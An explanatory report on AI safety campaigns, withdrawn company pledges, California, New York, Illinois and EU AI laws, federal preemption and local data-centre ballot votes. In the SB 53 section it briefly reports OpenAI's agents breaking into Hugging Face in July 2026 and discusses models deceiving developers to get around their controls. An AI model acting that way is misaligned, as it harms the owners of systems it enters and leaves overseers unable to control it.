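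Trazzi organised the San Francisco march of 21 March, which went to Anthropic's headquarters among others. About 200 people came, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests of this kind, according to Understanding AI. Trazzi told the publication that he chose the conditional pause again because he wanted a demand that staff and executives at AI companies could support, rather than the largest possible crowd. A later march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew just over 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*. The marchers called for an international agreement, including China, to stop training more powerful models while leaving existing ones in use.

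None of the three marches got a promise from a company. Turnout in London was several times that of the summer before, but turnout in San Francisco barely changed between the two marches. A crowd of 200 can't threaten a company's revenue, so Trazzi's focus on employees makes sense. He said support from Google staff had been crucial to the hunger strike, and he hoped for the same from Anthropic employees who joined because they "thought the company would scale responsibly". Those employees had a new reason to question that, because Anthropic had changed its safety policy less than four weeks before the march.

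### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger that its models might reach and the safeguards each level would require. The company promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's own staff wrote the policy, and no campaign had forced the company to adopt it, so it is a good test of the idea that companies keep the commitments they helped to design.

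Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. If a rival were close behind, it would continue. In place of the promise, the company committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody. On this view, it would only give the lead to less careful developers. The company also pointed out that governments had not introduced the rules it once expected, that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, and that it could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help.

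Critics reply that competition was the reason for making the promise, since a commitment to stop is needed only when stopping is hard. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, thought the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm. If Anthropic is right about the effects of a lone pause, other developers' promises to pause alone are worth little too, even those they have not withdrawn.

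The promise lasted 29 months, so it also meets the two-year standard. The companies kept both this promise and Google's pledge while that was easy, and dropped them when competitors made them hard to keep. California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this, because although it requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, it lets them change the framework if they explain why.

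Customers didn't punish Anthropic for dropping the promise. Four days later, Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart because the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. Customers could follow a public quarrel between a company and the government far more easily than a revision to a long technical policy. As in the model, a company's reputation benefits from safety only when enough people are paying attention to it.

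### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often AI companies keep their word, which individual cases can't show. They used the eight voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated material. The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures.

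The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers could count only what companies had made public. The commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons for saying little about its security.

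The table covers each of these cases up to December 2026. "Outside authority" means a court or official that could force the company to keep its promises.

| Case | Main demand | What the company did | What remains | Could an outside authority enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build warfare technology | Let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons | Google removed the promise in February 2025 | No |
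| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | Keep the non-profit in control | Kept it in control and agreed to safety conditions | Conditions apply, but are under two years old | Yes, the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Google DeepMind's safety reports, 2025 | Deadlines for publishing safety evaluations | Accepted no deadline, but published a report with its next major model | No promise to PauseAI | Not the Seoul commitments, though California law has required similar reports since January 2026 |
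| Hunger strikes, 2025 | Stop, or promise to stop if others do | Hassabis later said he would probably advocate a joint pause | A remark | No |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | End political donations, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons work | Tightened the contract's wording on surveillance | Boycott still active in June 2026 | Only OpenAI and the Pentagon can act on the contract |
| London and San Francisco marches, 2026 | Pause or slow development | No promise | Nothing to keep | No |
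| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 (no campaign) | None | Promised to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 | No |

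## AI laws passed under public attention and what happened to them afterwards

Laws are harder to drop than company promises. But legislators usually weaken a bill to get it passed, so a campaign can get a law that leaves out most of what it wanted. Comparing drafts of the bill shows what the campaign lost, and sometimes why.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it.

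The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down, all before training began. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

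Wiener had already dropped three major provisions in August 2024, after companies including Anthropic objected. They would have created a state agency for frontier models, made companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and given the attorney general wide power to sue over poor safety practices before they caused harm. The amended bill replaced the agency with a nine-member board and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

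The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support, but OpenAI and other Silicon Valley companies still opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it. The bill passed the state Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

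### The governor's reasons and the report he asked for

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored what people used a model for, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

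A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The new law still selects models by computing power, the feature he had criticised most clearly, and adds a revenue test that exempts more developers from the main duties. It drops SB 1047's audits, ban on risky releases and damages claims. His veto message was therefore a poor guide to what he would accept, although a badly drawn threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light.

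When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, their June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and warned that competition was undermining safety.

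Wiener's new bill, SB 53, started in January 2025 with only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. He added the transparency duties in July, within weeks of the report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) says the law responds to the report's recommendations, and Cuéllar, Li and Chayes endorsed it in the same announcement.

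This is fairly good evidence that a losing campaign shaped a later law. The campaign got SB 1047 to Governor Newsom's desk, the veto led him to ask for a report, and Wiener used the report to write a bill Newsom could sign. Newsom might have commissioned some study anyway, since in September 2023 he had ordered state agencies to analyse AI risks to infrastructure. But without a bill to veto, he would have had much less reason to ask how California should regulate frontier developers.

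Two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. The campaign's message also changed. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom that children might be safer today if social media had faced basic guardrails from the start. That argument was probably more persuasive than one about extinction, given how badly extinction does in message tests.

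The industry was divided this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names put millions of dollars into a last-minute campaign against the bill.

The Senate passed SB 53 in a final vote of 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the vote on SB 1047. The legislature had been willing to pass that stronger bill, so Wiener's concessions mainly served to get the governor's signature and to reduce opposition that might have prevented it.

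### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text Newsom signed. Both bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers whose model also cost over $100 million in computing to train | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
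| Harm the bill aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and switch off models it controls | No such duty |
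| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026 | None required, but the developer must explain how it uses outside assessors |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Other liability | Attorney general could also seek damages | Civil penalties only |
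| Whistleblower rules | Cover employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |

Bargaining greatly reduced the penalties. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with the main duties. But the attorney general can seek that penalty even when nobody has been hurt, for example if a company fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework.

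SB 53's narrower definition of an incident may matter as much as the missing audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did not physically hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so developers might not have to report a similar escape.

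A summer draft of SB 53 still required outside audits starting in 2030, but the September amendments removed them. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by technology companies. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects. An engineer who notices a danger but doesn't work on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

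The remaining provisions still add something to voluntary promises. The leading developers had already chosen to publish safety frameworks, as legislators acknowledged in the law, but now they must publish one and follow it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Outsiders otherwise learn very little about those models. But the summaries are confidential, so campaigners can't use them to check on a company.

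Much of SB 53's effect depends on how California uses its powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's report, co-wrote the paper.

Newsom's record only partly supports Weiss-Blatt's argument in Techdirt that politicians who listen to doomsday warnings come to regret it. He rejected the stricter bill, SB 1047, but then signed a lighter one and asked for more. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that in November 2026 California published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If legislators adopt them, some of what was lost with SB 1047 could return.

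### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their frontier models. It would have barred them from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

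Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. New York governors often bargain this way because sponsors would usually rather accept changes than risk a veto. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

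Legislators in both states voted for a rule that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it did not become law because the governor objected. Public support may have been enough to get a law passed, but it didn't save this rule, which was the most demanding. The rule was also the hardest to explain to people outside the field, because someone would have had to decide what risk is "unreasonable" for a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

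Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The bill passed almost unanimously, which suggests that a state could by then regulate AI safety without a fight like the one over SB 1047. National Law Review expects the laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas to keep setting the standard that companies must meet.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

While states wrote these laws, technology companies and their allies in Washington tried to override them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. They argue that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection is reasonable for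 broad laws that cover ordinary businesses, but weaker for SB 53, whose main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

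In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a little-noticed clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. In this case publicity gave legislators information they lacked, which is easier than changing their minds.

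The opposition that formed over the next six weeks was unusually broad:

- 40 state attorneys general, from both parties, had written to Congress against the clause just before the House vote.
- About 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter in June.
- 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove it.
- Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and AI safety organisations campaigned against it.

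The new Alliance for Secure AI, one of the safety organisations, spent a six-figure sum on advertisements warning about advanced AI, with different messages for different political audiences. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, had been an early organiser of the Tea Party.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. With every Democrat opposed to the bill, they could lose no more than three of their own votes. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. He then offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for laws protecting performers' voices and likenesses. Those laws matter to Nashville's musicians. Blackburn accepted, faced heavy criticism and withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate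 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The moratorium was going to lose once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The important decisions came earlier, when a few Republicans refused to support it. Many of the people who persuaded them were officials defending their own powers, including governors, who can call senators directly. The coalition combined a public campaign with lobbying by officials, and nobody has separated their effects. The best evidence that the campaign mattered is that Blackburn reversed her position after a day of public criticism.

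### Preemption without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes Republicans circulating new language that party leaders hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Congress normally has to pass that bill, so clauses that would fail alone can pass as part of it. Negotiators left the preemption clause out after further protest.

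President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that, almost a year later, the main attempts to override state laws still relied on this order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), none of which was a statute. In the proposed statement, which it opened to comment in July 2026, the FTC claimed that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

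Pressure can still work without legal authority behind it. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier AI that resembled SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters. He plans to reintroduce the bill. By contrast, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in which the AI industry had campaigned against him.

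Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC objects that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted a narrower law from the start.

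The next attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when a bipartisan House draft combined duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, and the Alliance for Secure AI asked for a federal "floor", a national minimum that states could exceed.

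In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Campaigners had asked for the change to a minimum, but the election, in which Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, probably did more to make it possible. National Law Review now considers it far less likely that Congress will preempt state AI laws.

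### Are campaigns better at blocking than at passing?

The campaign against preemption has a better record so far than the campaigns for frontier AI laws. It defeated a measure that the House, the White House and most of the technology industry supported. Campaigners for frontier laws won in three states, but in California and New York they lost the clauses they cared about most.

Part of the explanation is that a bill has to pass several stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the governor, with an 80 per cent chance each time. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so its opponents succeed about two times in three even though they are the weaker side at every stage. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became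 law. Many of the others probably died because nobody pushed them.

Blocking a law also requires less agreement than writing one. Republican governors wanted to protect their states' powers, musicians wanted control over their voices, and safety groups wanted laws like SB 53. They could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on any rule for AI. If they had tried to write a law together, the governors and the safety groups might well have opposed each other.

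The threat was also easier to explain. Opponents could tell parents in Tennessee or Utah which state protections they could lose, while SB 1047's supporters had to describe disasters that hadn't happened. A Senate vote on a known date also helps, because a campaign doesn't have to hold people's attention for years.

But these advantages belong to whoever defends the status quo, often industry. Companies needed only Newsom's veto to stop SB 1047, and one White House letter may have been enough in Utah. Industry doesn't always win, though. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it. The comparison therefore shows mainly that American legislatures make change difficult. The moratorium stands out because its opponents stopped it after it had passed one chamber, even though the president's party wanted it.

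Blocking also has a disadvantage, because the other side can try again. If campaigners have an 80 per cent chance of defeating each attempt, their chance of defeating five in a row is also about 33 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since each defeat may discourage the next, but supporters of preemption came back within five months of losing 99 to 1. If campaigners pass a law such as SB 53, opponents have to undo it. A group that can only block may end up defending states' right to make AI laws when nobody has managed to pass any.

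### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can be used for almost anything.

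National governments were already working on that gap before ChatGPT's release. A compromise text in November 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI, and on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, governments agreed a common position that covered it. They can't have drafted that position in response to the publicity around ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying came early enough to have helped, but it was aimed at policymakers rather than the public.

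The publicity of 2023 probably affected how strict the rules became. In April, a group of leading members of the European Parliament published a reply to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules designed for it. Parliament's committees adopted such rules in May. The politicians cited the letter while they were still writing the law, which is better evidence of its influence than most later claims of credit, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity might have led to similar rules anyway.

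Negotiators then removed part of what Parliament had added. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, a young AI company in Paris, and Germany had a similar interest in Aleph Alpha. The deal reached that December kept binding rules but applied the strictest ones only to a small group of models. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, governments gave final approval in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

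Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet these duties since August 2025:

- Write technical documentation and give other companies the information they need to build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the material used for training.

The Act places more duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

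### A postponement six days before the deadline

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

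| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had a practical reason to postpone, because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the bodies writing them were far behind schedule. The political reasons included worries about European competitiveness, which Mario Draghi's 2024 report had increased, and pressure from the Trump administration. Late standards would be enough to explain a delay, so the postponement alone doesn't prove that political support for the Act had weakened in Europe.

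Delay also differs from repeal, because the duties remain in the law and will start on the new dates unless legislators act again. The Commission had first wanted the duties to start once it found that the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which makes it harder to extend the delay quietly. They also used the Omnibus to add a ban on AI-made intimate images, so they weren't only weakening the Act.

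Even so, a delay is a setback for campaigners. People who would have had protection against a biased hiring system in 2026 must wait until the end of 2027, and opponents get another 16 months to seek changes. Colorado's legislature also postponed its law at first, then replaced it before the new date arrived.

The duties for general-purpose models began on time, and the Omnibus left them in place, although the company heads had wanted them paused too. The richest companies therefore did not get the most relief, perhaps because several leading developers had by then signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, and already did much of the required work, such as testing and documentation. The high-risk rules cover far more companies, many of which had barely started preparing.

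### Which of these laws count as durable

| Rule | Adopted | Position in December 2026 | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | May 2024 | In force since August 2025 | Yes, counted from adoption, but with only 16 months in force |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | May 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No, because they have never applied |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | No |
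| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Too recent until September 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Starts in January 2027 | Too recent until December 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Enacted | Too recent until July 2028 |

Counting two years from adoption makes a law look more durable than it has proved to be if it took effect long after it was adopted. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have lasted two years since adoption, but nobody had to follow them for the first 15 months. It would be safer to treat their durability as provisional until August 2027, two years after they began to apply. The same caution applies to the Act's bans on some uses of facial recognition.

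SB 53 could have qualified early by surviving a serious attack, but no such attack has tested it yet. The 99 to 1 vote came before Newsom signed the bill. The preemption clause of November 2025 never reached a vote, and no court has ruled on whether federal law overrides SB 53. A ruling in the state's favour would be much stronger evidence than another year without a challenge.

Of the three sets of rules from 2024, Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties applied to thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, and neither took effect on time. The EU's general-purpose duties apply to a small number of developers, most of which can afford to comply. With only three cases, this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a rule for a few rich companies can be easier to keep in force than one for many ordinary businesses, even if the rich companies have the best lobbyists. The frontier laws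 in California and New York also apply to few developers, which may help the laws last.

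## Campaigns over data centres, children, intimate images and creative work

Frontier AI laws aim to prevent disasters that almost no voter has experienced. Other campaigns respond to harm that people have already suffered or expect near their homes. These campaigns should do better, and their gains should last longer, if the grievance is direct, the demand is specific, and it is made to a body that can grant it. The local votes on data centres come closest to meeting all three conditions.

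### Why the counts of the November votes differ

Published counts of the November 2026 votes differ on the number of measures, but developers won only one in each. In National Law Review's complete count, developers lost 40 of 41 measures. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report that relays Business Insider, gives 44 of 45, a figure from the ballot-tracking firm Redbud Consulting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that over 40 restrictions passed, which fits Redbud's 44 but not National Law Review's 40.

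The much lower figure of 33 comes from two sources. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a partial count from early on 4 November. Of 45 measures, 33 restrictions had passed, six were ahead, one had lost and five had no results yet. A second tracker, which Tom's Hardware cites, sorted 46 measures by what a yes vote would do. Of these, 33 would limit data centres, and all were set to pass. The other 13 would permit them, and 11 of those were heading for defeat. That would make 44 decisions against developers, 33 of them new restrictions.

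WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres. Developers lost, but the town gained no new rule, because the land kept its old zoning. A tracker that counts these as one vote will have a total three lower than a tracker that counts them as four.

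McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 of 47 in favour of limits in the year up to 13 November. That count includes earlier votes such as the one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66 per cent of voters in April chose to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). WOWO's total is also 47, but it covers only November and was missing two results.

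### What people objected to

Organisers and reporters mostly heard concerns about money. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who were already struggling with their bills and feared that data centres would raise electricity prices. Others disliked the noise, pollution, water use and official secrecy.

These concerns ranked differently in a survey. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain the opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. The survey doesn't prove the organisers wrong,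 because people may name the environment to a pollster and still vote according to their utility bills. But distrust of AI itself seems to have been a reason for only a minority.

Some of the objections were also weak on the facts. In September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar data centre at a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, though Understanding AI points out that data centres use little compared with other users, such as factories. The developer later withdrew. As with genetically modified crops in Europe, an inaccurate grievance can still move people, provided it feels direct.

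### How residents got a specific demand onto the ballot

Conserve Ohio, a statewide group that includes lawyers, gave Ohio residents a model law so that they didn't have to write their own. It worked with more than a dozen communities on their ballot language, and nine passed measures based on the model, which bans data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. According to National Law Review, thresholds around this level allow what the public considers a normal data centre and keep out the far larger "hyperscale" sites. Critics doubt that the number has a clear technical basis, but voters could tell exactly what they were banning.

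Even a very popular measure can fail to reach the ballot. Organisers in Upper Sandusky submitted 301 signatures after officials told them they needed 155 valid ones. Officials accepted 192, but organisers then learned that the city's charter required 212. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* recounts how they went out again hours before the deadline to collect more and qualified with 17 to spare. Nearly 77 per cent of voters then backed the ban. Officials elsewhere in Ohio now have a reason to listen to petitioners, after voters in Piqua passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project.

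Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents, was the only town to side with developers in November. Its voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large new projects. The vote was about 325 to 105, after the mayor and the local chamber of commerce opposed the measure. The Straits Times' *US midterms* quotes the organiser, Michael Swartz, saying that with the wording the town put on the ballot, "even I would've voted no".

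Developers won again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Builders were already at work in both Harwood and Clarksville, and neither vote would directly have stopped them. A Harwood councillor warned that the measure could lead the developer to take its site out of the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. Clarksville's deal included payments to replace taxes. Two small towns are limited evidence, but they suggest that residents become more willing to bargain once they expect the data centre to be built however they vote.

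### How much construction the campaigns stopped

Campaigners have had more success against individual projects than the bans they have won suggest. According to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, residents helped to block eight American data centre projects and delay nine others between March and June 2025. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that those 17 projects were worth $98 billion. The total is based on public documents and includes delays that may turn out to be short.

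One delayed project was a $17 billion development near Atlanta, held up by a county's 180-day pause. It appears to be Project Sail in Coweta County, which county leaders later approved by a very narrow vote in 2026. Opponents then collected more than 11,000 signatures. On 12 January 2027 voters will decide whether to undo the approval and ban all data centres in the county, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026). This will be a harder test than most of the November votes because it targets a project that already has its zoning.

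General bans have done much less so far. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, checked each active restriction against the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) gives the results:

| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Planned capacity in areas with a pause or ban | about 21 |
| Capacity those rules are likely to delay | about 2.3 |
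| US capacity expected in 2027 | 38 |

A pause changes a project's delivery date only if it covers the project's site, is in force when the developer needs a permit, lasts long enough to matter and leaves the developer no way around it. Most pauses don't meet all four conditions. Michigan had 45 pauses but almost no planned projects for them to affect. Brownsville, Texas, had removed the site of a SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so its pause didn't apply to the project. A Pennsylvania township succeeded in pushing a decision into 2027 because it acted before the developer, NorthPoint, had applied for permission.

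SemiAnalysis finished this audit before the November votes, and most of the rules it covered were temporary. Ohio's new charter amendments have no end date, so they may stop more projects. Sunbury's ban, for instance, applies to a $2 billion site where Amazon planned to start building in 2028. Most Ohio projects that already have permits will go ahead.

### State pauses and company pledges

State legislatures have been more reluctant than towns to pause data centre construction. By August 2026, lawmakers in 15 states had tried to do so, according to BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*. Six of those attempts had failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed another. After that veto, MultiState observed communities turning to ballot measures.

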